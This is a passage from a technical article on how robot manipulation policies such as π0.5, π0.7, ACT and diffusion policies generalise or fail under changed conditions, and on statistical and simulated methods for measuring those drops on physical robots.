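The corrected velocity is $\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$, where $a$ strengthens the image route and $b$ weakens the direct one. Setting $b = 1$ removes the direct contribution entirely. Without retraining, the correction raised the share of attempts that reached the moved object from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and task success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Nearly half the attempts still didn't reach the object, so the direct route cannot fully explain the failures.

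### Look-alike objects

Even if nobody moves the target, the arm may move toward a similar object nearby. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained ACT, a widely used policy that predicts chunks of actions, on 100 clean demonstrations of each of two simulated tasks. In one, the arm moves an object from a random position into a fixed container. In the other, the container's position also varies. Without similar objects nearby, the policies succeeded in 98.5 and 99.7 per cent of attempts.

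The researchers then added objects and containers that matched the targets in colour, in shape or in neither, and measured each stage separately. With three objects of the target's colour on the table in the second task, the arm picked up the right one only 39.2 per cent of the time. After a correct pick, it lifted the object in 93.8 per cent of attempts, and after that it placed it correctly in 95.5 per cent. The overall success rate was therefore about 35 per cent, with almost all of the loss coming from the choice of object. For containers, shape mattered more. Adding two containers of the target's shape barely affected picking but reduced correct placement to 33.9 per cent. Chavan and colleagues point out that the relative importance of colour and shape may be specific to these objects.

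They tried three changes to make the policy more robust. The simplest was to paste artificial rivals into the training images but keep the recorded actions, which still led to the real target. The full version also trained part of the network's attention to focus on the object while picking and on the container while placing, and gave the policy a small picture of each target. The table shows success with a mixture of rivals in the scene.

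| Policy | Fixed container, simulation | Varying container, simulation | Fixed container, physical arm | Varying container, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.5% | 14.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pasted rivals only | 100% | 64.0% | not tested | not tested |
| All three changes | 94.5% | 88.5% | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Pasting in rivals worked because it separated the cue from the action. It needed no new demonstrations, but somebody has to guess in advance which cue the policy will misuse. Making the policy insensitive to rivals was also not enough. With pasted rivals alone, the network's internal state hardly changed when rivals appeared, even less than in the full version, but it recorded the container's position less distinctly, so the arm had no reliable basis for placing the object.

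In a small experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained π0.5 further on 231 recordings of a seven-step procedure for handling medical instruments. The right destination depended on the instrument's state, with a visible mark standing in for contamination. The policy had also learned with a visual highlight on the target. It succeeded in all 25 trials with this highlight and in 20 of 25 without it. All five failures occurred among the ten trials that required a choice of destination. The trials are few, but they show how a policy could move normally and still put a contaminated instrument in the clean tray.

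### Replaying the demonstrations

These shortcuts concern which cue selects the movement, but the movement itself may also be less flexible than it looks. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that a diffusion policy trained on few demonstrations works much like a lookup table, matching the current images to the most similar ones from training and outputting the actions that accompanied them, with little adjustment.

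To test this, they trained a diffusion policy on a physical robot with 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each of 30 positions spread over the workspace. They left out a square in the middle. To measure how closely a new action sequence $\tau^{(r)}$ copied a demonstration, they used the score

$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau^{(r)}, \tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)}, \tau^{(2)})}$$

Here, $\tau^{(1)}$ and $\tau^{(2)}$ are the closest and second-closest demonstrations, and $s$ is the average distance between matched points. If those two demonstrations are 10 cm apart and the new sequence is 1 cm from the closest, the score is 0.9. A sequence halfway between them scores 0.5.

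When the cup was between the training positions, the policy closely followed one of the four neighbouring demonstrations. If it had learned to adapt its reach to the cup's position, it should have produced an intermediate movement. The researchers also replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or dog. The policy still produced an action sequence from its training data, often one of the same one or two, so an unusual input need not lead to unusual movements.

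A simple experiment by He and colleagues shows why the amount of data matters. They trained diffusion networks to generate points along the outline of a star. A large network trained on only 20 example points reproduced those points, but with 100,000 it generated the whole outline. Diffusion policies for robots often have more than 100 million parameters and only 50 to 200 demonstrations, which is closer to the 20-point case.

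Replay can still be useful, since the robot looks up a new sequence after every chunk and the gripper has some tolerance. If the policy replays the nearest demonstration without correcting on the way, and the gripper can be up to 2 cm off, the demonstrations must be closely spaced. On a square grid with spacing $d$, the worst position is $d/\sqrt{2}$ from the nearest demonstration, so $d$ can be at most about 2.8 cm. A 40 by 40 cm area would then need about 200 demonstrations, or about 800 with a tolerance of 1 cm. Each further feature that changes the movement, such as the cup's orientation, multiplies this number. Corrections between chunks reduce it, but a policy that mostly replays still needs many demonstrations for precise work over a large area.

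In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, presented at the ICLR conference, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) also built an explicit lookup table, which ran about 300 times faster than the diffusion policy and performed as well at the demonstrated cup positions. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because different mechanisms can produce equal scores. The claim is also limited to small datasets, and they expect that policies trained on much more data may move towards real generalisation. Nor does it apply equally to every type of policy. They reported that ACT adapted its actions in unfamiliar situations but was brittle there, while GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, showed a mixture of adaptation and memorisation.

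### What broader data can supply

The usual answer to these failures is to train on more varied data. If mugs stand on coasters in one home, in sinks in another and on shelves in a third, using coasters to locate mugs no longer predicts the recorded actions, and training penalises it. This works only if the exceptions are common enough. If mug and coaster are apart in only one demonstration in a hundred, a network that relies on the coaster still fits 99 per cent of them and may memorise the rest.

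Different sources add different kinds of variety to the training data. Recordings from many homes vary the furniture, lighting and objects. Recordings from several kinds of robot let a heavier arm benefit from a skill that is easy to demonstrate on a light one. Images and text from the web cover many more objects than any robotics laboratory could buy, but not the movements for handling them. More variety does not remove a cue that holds in all of these sources. If every operator in every home lifts only empty cups, the data contain no example of a careful lift.

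Knowledge a network learned from the web can also fade when it learns to control robots. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared three related VLAs that started from the same vision-language model. Before robot training, when this model was given an object's name, its attention followed the object when it moved. After training on robot data, π0.5 kept this ability, but π0 and one of its variants did not.

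The order of training also matters. The π0.5 policy that returned to old locations had trained first on broad data and then on LIBERO, whose scenes keep objects in predictable places. The policy still had the information it needed from the broad training, but it learned a shortcut from the narrow data. A hospital or factory could create the same problem by adapting a general model with a few hundred recordings from one table.

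Some visual changes require very little new data. VLAs often fail when the camera moves, although the arm's task remains the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, suspected that the new view merely shifts the features that the network extracts from the image, while the rest of the policy still works. They left π0.5 unchanged and added a correction to those features:

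$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

In this formula, $F$ contains the visual features, $\gamma$ rescales each one and $\beta$ shifts it. Together, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ contain about 4,000 adjustable numbers, which Li and colleagues fitted with a single human demonstration per task. This raised success under new camera views from 48.5 to 87.1 per cent on the simulated LIBERO tasks. A larger correction inside the visual part of the network, with 4.7 million adjustable numbers, reached 90.8 per cent.

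Such a small correction could hardly have taught the policy new movements, so it must already have had most of the ability. The method requires someone to record a new demonstration, so it is less helpful if nobody notices that a camera has moved. There is also no reason to expect a similar correction to work when the task requires a different movement, as with the higher shelf in the cup example.

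### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence published the most direct tests of broad training on physical robots. In 2025, it released π0.5, a model trained on data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, from other robots, and from the web. The company tested it in homes outside the training data, on chores such as putting dishes in a sink or laundry in a basket. As the number of training homes increased, the results approached those of a comparison model that had also trained on data from the test homes. The company reported that π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. It also described cases in which the robot's arm hid a spill from the camera, or the robot repeatedly opened and closed a drawer.

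Its successor π0.7, released in April 2026, has about five billion parameters and is trained on a wider mix of data, including failed attempts, runs by earlier models and videos of people. A model that simply imitated all this data would also copy the mistakes, so Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, label recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies the highest quality and no mistakes. The prompt can also include images, generated by a separate network, of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

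In a laundry-folding experiment, researchers trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings, and on all of them. With labels, performance kept improving as weaker recordings lowered the average quality of the data, but without labels, adding those recordings could make the policy worse. More data therefore helps most when the model can tell good examples from bad ones.

All the π0.7 results come from the developer's own tests. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to the model, the robot received sequences of three to six instructions in 14 scenarios, such as tidying objects or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed clearly more of the instructions than either of the company's two earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6.

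Another experiment tested for shortcuts. In the training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, but the test instruction asked for the opposite. A policy that relied on the familiar scene would repeat the usual sorting. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors on this test and on moving food from the microwave to the fridge, a direction the company had never recorded. For the second task, it depended on the generated images of the intended result, because the language input alone did not reliably override the trained behaviour.

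### A new robot and new tasks

Ai and colleagues tested whether a skill could transfer to a different robot by having π0.7 fold T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms. The training data included other tasks on these arms but no laundry folding. The folding demonstrations came mostly from a smaller, lighter robot, whose operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better, so it did not simply replay the demonstrated motion.

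For comparison, ten experienced operators each made three attempts to fold a shirt with the UR5e arms. They averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots, but had never folded a shirt with this one and received no warm-up. They succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts and π0.7 in 80 per cent. With credit for partial completion, the operators scored 90.9 per cent and the policy 85.6 per cent.

The sample is too small to show that the two success rates are nearly equal. If 24 of 30 attempts succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 90 per cent. (No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6 per cent, so the count or the scoring must differ slightly from the paper's description.) Practised operators might also quickly do better than they did in their first three attempts. The result is still strong evidence of transfer, because a policy without any usable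 folding skill on this robot would succeed far less than 80 per cent of the time.

The model could also do some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues say success often exceeds 90 per cent on familiar tasks, but is between 60 and 80 per cent on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

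Longer tasks were harder. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes an attempt to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, the robot made some false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person guided it through steps such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The company then used recordings of this coaching to train a second policy that issues the steps itself, and the robot performed about as well without the person. This required no new demonstrations of movements, but a person had to work out the right sequence of steps.

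Ai and colleagues also tested whether the variety of the data mattered or only the amount. They trained one model without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data. The first model did substantially worse on several new short tasks, while the second performed similarly to a model trained on all the data.

### Recombination or interpolation

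Physical Intelligence interprets these results as early signs that π0.7 can recombine skills, such as opening one appliance and putting food into another, to do a task that no recording contains. A more cautious reading is that the training data are so large that most "new" tasks closely resemble recorded ones, and the policy interpolates between those. The difference matters for predicting failures, because a policy that interpolates should be trusted only near its recordings, whereas one that recombines could handle a task far from them if it has mastered the parts.

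The air fryer example shows how hard it is to decide whether a task is new. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two episodes in which a robot closed or moved an air-fryer basket, along with related recordings in a public dataset made with a different arm. These look quite different from the new task, which supports the view that the policy recombined skills it had already learned. But the search also shows that the company initially didn't know what its own data contained. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain related skills under other labels or as incidental parts of other tasks, and that they cannot definitively say which tasks are new. They add that generalisation may consist of recombining familiar pieces, and that the practical benefit is similar either way.

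That is reasonable for a user who wants a sweet potato cooked, but less satisfactory for someone who has to estimate the risk of an untried task. The experiment with the most varied fifth of the data doesn't show whether the policy combines separate skills or interpolates between similar tasks, since varied data supply both more separate skills and more tasks that closely resemble the test tasks. The success rates don't show this either. Three independent steps that each work 90 per cent of the time would give 73 per cent for the whole task, which fits the reported range of 60 to 80 per cent, but a policy that interpolates over a moderate distance could score the same.

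Experiments that remove chosen recordings and retrain the model would separate the two readings better.

| Experiment | Expected if the policy interpolates | Expected if it recombines |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the recordings most similar to the new task, but keep examples of each skill it needs | Success falls sharply | Success changes little |
| Keep the similar recordings, but remove other examples of one necessary skill | Success changes little | Success falls |
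| Test many new pairings of known skills and objects | Success depends on the distance to the nearest recorded pairing | Success depends on how well the separate parts work |

Each removal needs a control in which researchers remove the same number of recordings at random. Emukpere and colleagues ran a small version of the first experiment with held-out pairings, and SmolVLA failed completely on them. This shows that a policy can handle familiar objects in familiar places but fail on a new pairing of them. It is weak evidence about π0.7, which has about eleven times as many parameters and far more varied data.

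These experiments would be expensive to run on a large model, and only a group with access to its full training data could run them. Outsiders can still move an object, add a look-alike or reverse an instruction, then record which object the arm approaches and whether the task succeeds. Such tests reveal particular shortcuts even when nobody can tell how new the task is to the model.

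## Measuring distribution shift on physical robots

Moving an object and watching where the arm goes can reveal that a policy relies on a shortcut. To measure how much the change lowers the policy's success rate, an engineer also has to know how often the policy succeeds without the change, keep everything else the same, and run enough trials to rule out luck.

### One task and one change

Suppose an engineer wants to know how the new lamp affects the cup robot's performance. The base task is to put the cup on the shelf in daylight, which the demonstrations cover well. The lighting is the perturbation factor, the one feature that the engineer varies on purpose. They mark twenty spots on the left half of the table and run the policy twice from each spot, once in daylight and once under the lamp. A coin toss decides which light comes first, so that gradual changes, such as wear on the gripper,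 don't favour either condition. They score every run by the same rule, subtract one success rate from the other, and calculate how much chance could have changed the difference.

Keeping the rest of the scene fixed takes effort. Gao and colleagues, who tested VLAs on an arm at a sink, regularly compared the live camera image with the recorded demonstrations and adjusted the scene when the two no longer matched. They recoloured the sink's pixels in software to test a red sink, and raised the robot's table to test a lower one.

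The policy must also be trained on the base task. Otherwise, the test compares one unfamiliar situation with another. The public dataset behind these VLAs included a similar sink, but with other objects in other places, so Gao and colleagues also trained the policies on 10 or 50 demonstrations of each base task, recorded on the test set-up. A low success rate on the base task limits how far performance can fall. If a policy succeeds 10 per cent of the time, no change can lower its success rate by more than 10 percentage points, even if the same change would cause a much larger drop in a better policy.

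### One carrot and seven kinds of change

STAR-Gen, a taxonomy by Gao and colleagues, labels changes to the images as visual, to the instruction as semantic and to the expert's movement as behavioural. These labels, alone or combined, give seven categories. Within these, the taxonomy lists 22 axes, such as "viewpoint" or "object poses", each of which groups several perturbation factors.

The table lists variations of the task "put carrot on plate". The scores are for a third-party version of π0 and for MiniVLA, a smaller VLA. The purple and heavy carrots are examples of two categories that the experiments left out.

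| Category | Change | π0 | MiniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | None | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Visual | The sink is red | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Visual | The camera has moved | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Semantic | "Put the orange object on the plate" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Behavioural | The carrot is heavier than it looks | not tested | not tested |
| Visual and behavioural | The sink is lower | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
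| Visual and behavioural | A baby carrot replaces the carrot | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Semantic and behavioural | "Put carrot in sink" | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Visual and semantic | The carrot is purple, and an instruction that names its colour changes too | not tested | not tested |
| All three | A ball replaces the carrot: "put ball on plate" | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The full experiment covered four base tasks and 55 changes, with five trials per condition for each of three models, for a total of 885 trials. The models generally performed better under purely visual changes than under changes that required a different movement. The exception was moving the camera, which usually caused them to fail. They also performed poorly on reworded instructions, although each contained a language model trained on vast amounts of text.

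The seven categories are complete for a policy that receives images and words, because they follow from its inputs and outputs. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the axes subjectively and could group the same changes differently. If one team counts rewording as a single axis and another divides it into five, the same policy will get a different average score across axes.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *MVG-WAM* (2026) compares two policies on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the simulated LIBERO tasks with altered conditions. The newer policy raised overall success from 68.7 to 70.4 per cent. It beat the older one by 12 percentage points when the camera was moved, but did worse when the lighting or the wording of the instructions changed. Someone who plans to keep the camera fixed would learn little from the overall score.

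Gao and colleagues checked whether models that did well on one axis also did well on others in the same category. The average correlation was 0.84 among the visual axes but −0.07 among the semantic ones. A model that follows both "pick up the carrot" and "lift the carrot" may still fail when the instruction calls the carrot "the orange object". These correlations are rough because they come from so few models, but they are a reason to test several kinds of rewording rather than just one.

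### What the score counts

A success rate doesn't measure harm or show how far a failed run got. Many researchers address the second problem by scoring progress. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to set a fallen cup upright. It scored 0.5 for coming within 10 cm of the cup, 2 for grabbing it and 3 for standing it up. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark, divides each skill into equally weighted stages, such as reach, grasp and lift.

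Such scales show where a run broke down, so an engineer learns more from a few dozen trials. However, the points are a matter of judgement. An average of 1.5 out of 3 could also come from a policy that always stops halfway or from one that succeeds half the time and otherwise does nothing. The scales also measure progress rather than harm. In the cup task, dropping the cup onto its rim from a nearly upright position earned 2.5 out of 3, though it would be one of the worst outcomes if the cup held hot tea.

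### How much of a drop could be luck

Suppose the cup robot succeeds in 18 of 20 daylight trials and 14 of 20 under the lamp. The observed rates are 90 and 70 per cent, but another twenty trials would give somewhat different numbers. A confidence interval shows which true success rates are compatible with the result. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, with $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is

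$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If many teams repeated the experiment, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0–43% |
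| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38–96% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |

The intervals for 18 and 14 successes overlap between 70 and 85 per cent. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant, so it is better to calculate an interval for the drop itself. A standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals puts the change in success rate between a loss of 43 percentage points and a gain of 5, so the lamp may have made no difference. With 90 and 70 successes in 100 trials each, the interval would run from a loss of 9 points to a loss of 31.

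Matched trials help because some spots on the table are harder than others. If the robot fails from the same two spots in both lights, those failures provide no evidence about the lamp's effect. Only the spots where the outcomes differ are informative. Suppose there are four of these, and in all four the robot succeeded in daylight and failed under the lamp. Even if the light made no difference, the robot would do better in the same light at all four spots one time in eight, which is also the chance that four coin tosses all match. With six such spots and none in the other direction, the chance would fall to about one in 32.

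Large effects take fewer trials to detect. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) tested three policies on picking up and placing an object in two cluttered scenes, with 54 trials per policy. One policy succeeded 32 times, and the others succeeded 2 and 0 times. The intervals for 32 and 2 successes, 46–71 and 1–13 per cent, do not overlap. These results rank the policies in clutter, but measuring how much clutter lowered each policy's success rate would also require its score in a tidy scene.

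Testing many changes also makes false positives likely. If none of 55 changes had any effect, an analyst who accepts a 5 per cent risk of error on each test would still expect to report two or three drops. The carrot scores are therefore more useful for choosing what to test next than for proving that a particular change matters.

### Distance between inputs

One might hope to avoid these trials by measuring how far the new images are from the training images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a formula compares the lists. A common choice is the cosine similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$,

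$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The calculation needs only a few images and no rollouts, so it can be useful for finding situations that deserve a test. But it measures the change in the input, and the same change in the input can have very different effects on performance.

In the sink trials, Gao and colleagues moved the camera in a scene containing a carrot and a knife. π0 then succeeded in 5 of 5 trials when the instruction named the knife, but in none when the instruction named the carrot. Before the move, it had succeeded in 4 of 5 carrot trials. The starting images had changed by the same amount in both cases, so no measure of image distance could have predicted the difference. If the true success rates were equal, a split this complete would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

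A distance of zero doesn't guarantee success either, because the full cup from the first section looks the same as the empty one until the arm lifts it. A red sink changes much of the image, yet π0 still succeeded in 5 of 5 trials with the carrot, though its score with the knife fell from 5 of 5 to 2 of 5. Gao and colleagues considered measuring how far each change was from its base task but decided that such distances were too hard to define. They suggest that future work test whether any distance measure predicts performance.

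Sedlacek and colleagues used one such measure to compare their simulator with reality. They showed π0 a real and a simulated video of the same movement and recorded which parts of each image the action component attended to. The average cosine similarity between the real and simulated attention maps was 0.85. They cite earlier work in which this measure was a good indicator of unfamiliar episodes, but 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing the similarity at which π0 begins to fail. Two nearly identical attention maps can also lead to grasps a centimetre apart. Their trials with matched real and simulated rollouts are much stronger evidence of how closely the simulator matches reality.

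### Blind trials and pairwise comparisons

An operator who hopes a new policy will do better may put a cup in a slightly easier place, or wait longer before calling a run a failure. To prevent this, the Toyota Research Institute used blind, randomised trials in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A computer chose the order of the policies, and the people running the robot didn't know which policy was controlling it.

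The Toyota Research Institute uses the term "large behaviour models" for policies trained on many tasks at once, in this case an extension of the diffusion policy. It compared them with single-task policies in about 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. After further training on a particular task, the large behaviour models did better overall and coped better with changed conditions. They also needed only a fraction of the usual data to learn a new task. Sedlacek and colleagues point out that the institute needed hundreds of controlled trials and relied heavily on simulation to get statistically clear results. Most laboratories test far less, and according to Liao and colleagues, published evaluations usually run fewer than 15 trials per task.

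*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators choose their own scenes and instructions instead of using fixed tasks. The evaluators, at seven institutions, all used the same type of robot, an arm on a movable table. For each comparison, a server assigned two policies without naming them. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting positions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and recorded which was better and why.

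To turn such preferences into a ranking, statisticians often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets the probability that policy A beats policy B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

If policy A's ability exceeds policy B's by 1, A should win about 73 per cent of the time. The model does not account for the task, but a task that is trivial or impossible for both policies gives little evidence of which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added hidden groups of tasks to the model, each with its own difficulty and its own effect on each policy, and estimated all of these from the preferences.

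Evaluators made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. As a reference, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The ranking from the paired comparisons matched this reference more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and it was already good after about 100 comparisons. This check somewhat favours the paired method, because the pairs and the reference used the same scenes. It still supports the suspicion that a ranking based on one laboratory's chosen tasks may not hold elsewhere.

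A ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is good enough, since one policy can beat another while both fail most of the time. Atreya and colleagues add that free choice of scenes makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, so their method complements controlled tests such as STAR-Gen's. *RoboDojo* instead offers standardised robots and scene resets that researchers can use remotely for 18 physical tasks. It also includes 42 simulated tasks.

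### Choosing the next trial

When several factors vary, the number of possible tests grows quickly. Liao and colleagues tested a π0 model that they had adapted to a UR5e arm. They placed objects on an 11-by-11 grid, at three table heights and with three camera locations, which gives 1,089 combinations. The arm could reach 804 of these for each of the first two tasks. They ran 2,331 real trials in all, at about a minute each, and used the results to find out how few trials would have been enough.

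Their method, active testing, trains a second model to predict the robot's score from the conditions. After 30 trials under random conditions, the computer repeats three steps:

1. It fits the predictive model to all results so far.
2. It finds the untested combination whose result should be most informative.
3. The operator tests that combination and adds the score to the data.

One version of the predictive model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions produce similar scores. It expresses the similarity of two combinations $x$ and $x'$ as

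$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale, $x_i$ is the value of factor $i$, and the data determine its length scale $\ell_i$. If the length scale for position is 15 cm, scores at two points 15 cm apart have a correlation of 37 per cent, and at 30 cm about 2 per cent. A short length scale means that the factor matters a great deal, so the computer has to test it at many values.

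The best version instead used several neural networks and chose combinations for which each network made a confident prediction but the predictions disagreed. Such disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data. Another trial can reduce this uncertainty, while chance variation remains however many trials one runs.

With a budget of 100 trials, active testing typically matched random testing's best accuracy with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The researchers ran this comparison on a computer, using results from the completed set of trials. They assumed that the policy would score the same each time under the same conditions, which they had found to be roughly true. An engineer who uses the method should report the predictive model's average for all combinations, because active testing picks uninformative easy cases less often, which makes the raw success rate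 misleading. A model that predicts smooth changes can also miss a narrow region of failure between two tested points.

Liao and colleagues found that object position mattered most, camera location somewhat less and table height least. But they moved the objects by about 15 cm, the camera by about 75 cm and the table by 2.5 cm, and they warn that the ranking depends on the size of each change. Raising the table by 20 cm might well have had the largest effect. The policy also did much worse on the lowest table than on the highest, although it had equal numbers of demonstrations for both, so the number of demonstrations alone doesn't determine the score.

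### Harder versions of the task

The new table height in that study was 2 inches, between the 1-inch and 3-inch heights in the demonstrations. The new camera location was also between two that the demonstrations covered. A policy can handle such cases by interpolating between demonstrations.

Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that common tests of lighting, clutter or new objects have the same weakness. They propose making the task itself progressively harder than anything in the training data. Researchers test language models in a similar way, for example by asking them to count further than in their training examples. To illustrate, testers could train a robot on demonstrations of stacking two and three cups, then ask it to stack four, five and six. A policy that has learned how to add a cup to a stack should keep going,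 whereas one that has memorised the two demonstrated sequences should stop or fail at four.

Macaluso and colleagues report that VLAs that cope with distracting objects fail these tests. They conclude that the problem is different from those that more data and larger models address. This conclusion depends on what counts as failure, because a harder task usually gives the robot more chances to make a mistake. If the robot places each cup correctly 90 per cent of the time, it completes a stack of four in about 66 per cent of attempts and a stack of six in about 53 per cent, even if it has learned the rule for stacking perfectly. A drop to zero at four cups would be much better evidence that it hasn't learned the rule. A fair test therefore compares the policy's success rate on the whole task with the rate expected from its success on single steps.

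### Simulated robots and generated video

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight and change one feature of the scene while holding everything else exactly constant. But its results are useful only if the policy responds to the simulated scene as it would to a real one.

A simulated robot arm often follows commands differently from a real one. For REALM, Sedlacek and colleagues therefore adjusted 14 friction and inertia parameters for the simulated joints until replayed movements matched those of the real arm. They then compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts, covering three vision-language-action models, seven tasks and five changes in test conditions. Average progress in simulation correlated strongly with average progress on the real arm.

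Correlation alone would be weak evidence that a simulator predicts how much a change affects a policy. Suppose a policy scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three tasks, both on a real robot and in simulation. A new lamp then lowers every real score by 0.15 but every simulated score by only 0.05. The two sets of scores still correlate perfectly, because all the scores within each set fell by the same amount, but the simulated drop is only a third of the real one. In REALM, the real and simulated scores are also close to equal, which is stronger evidence. The five changes compared were visual or behavioural, so the comparison doesn't cover changes of instruction.

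The main experiment applied 15 changes to ten tasks, with 25 rollouts per combination for each VLA. To measure the effect of a change $p$, Sedlacek and colleagues used the root mean squared deviation

$$\text{RMSD}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^{p}_{m,t} - r^{\text{default}}_{m,t}\right)^2}$$

where $r$ is the average progress of model $m$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $M$ and $T$ are the numbers of models and tasks. An unfamiliar object had the largest effect, followed by a new object position and added distracting objects. Instructions that required general knowledge came fourth. Changes in lighting and in blur and contrast had the smallest effects. A new object position lowered average progress by 0.12 for both π0 and its close relative π0-FAST, while a new camera position sometimes raised it.

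Because the formula squares each difference, gains count as much as losses, and chance alone produces a positive value. If scores from single rollouts had a standard deviation of 0.3, comparing averages of 25 rollouts would give an RMSD of about 0.08 even for a change with no effect. The purely visual changes all had values of 0.12 or more, so part of the smaller effects may be noise. The ranking of the larger effects is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the smaller ones.

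An earlier simulated benchmark, *The Colosseum* (2024), varied 14 features of 20 tasks, including colours, textures, object sizes, lighting and camera position. Changing one feature at a time reduced the success rates of five policies by 30 to 50 per cent. When similar changes were made on a real robot, the simulated results accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation in the real ones ($R^2 = 0.614$). This is enough to find likely weaknesses, but predictions about any particular one could still be quite wrong.

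Google DeepMind replaced the simulator with its video model Veo in 2025. Engineers edited an image of a real scene, for example by adding an unfamiliar object or changing the background. Veo then generated the camera images that should follow from the policy's commands, and the policy responded to those images. The company compared the predicted results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of its Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks. According to its report, the generated videos correctly predicted which versions performed better and which kinds of change reduced performance more.

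This saves the work of building every object in a simulator. But Sedlacek and colleagues note that users of such learned models can't set an object's mass or a lamp's brightness exactly, and that the physics isn't guaranteed to be right. A video may convincingly show a cup staying in a grip too weak to hold it. A physical test would be hard to replace for the full cup, because the danger comes from weight and motion.

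### Changes in combination

A robot in a new home may face a new lamp, a higher shelf and a different cup all at once. *MVG-WAM* measured the effect of such changes in simulation, using two policies trained on 2,500 demonstrations in tidy scenes. In new trials in tidy scenes, the policies succeeded in 72.6 and 69.8 per cent of attempts. When the simulator randomised the conditions, their success rates fell to 29.2 and 1.3 per cent, a gap that their results in tidy scenes had barely indicated.

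Success can collapse this way even if the changes don't worsen one another's effects. Liao and colleagues found that drops on their robot were roughly additive, so the loss from a new camera location and a new table height together was about the sum of the two separate losses. If losses add, three changes that each lower success by 30 percentage points would reduce a policy that always succeeds to 10 per cent success. In *The Colosseum*, several simultaneous changes reduced success by at least 75 per cent. Three independent changes that each removed 40 per cent of the remaining successes would together remove 78 per cent.

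Gao and colleagues tested pairs of changes at the sink, and some models still performed well. π0 succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with a moved object and a lower sink, and in 7 of 10 with distracting objects and an orange plate. It succeeded in only 1 of 10 when the instruction both named the object by its colour and used different verbs. But it had succeeded in only 2 of 10 when the instruction named the colour without changing the verbs, so the different verbs added little difficulty.

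In other cases, the robot fails only when several changes occur together. Suppose the lamp, the shelf and the new cup each shift the release point by 8 mm in the same direction, and the tolerance is 20 mm as before. The robot passes every test with one or two changes because the cup is at most 16 mm off, but with all three the cup is 24 mm off and falls. Backup cues can fail in the same way. If glare obscures the fixed camera's view, the policy may still find the cup with the wrist camera, and if something covers the wrist camera, it may still find the cup with the fixed one. Testing each fault separately would suggest that neither camera matters much.

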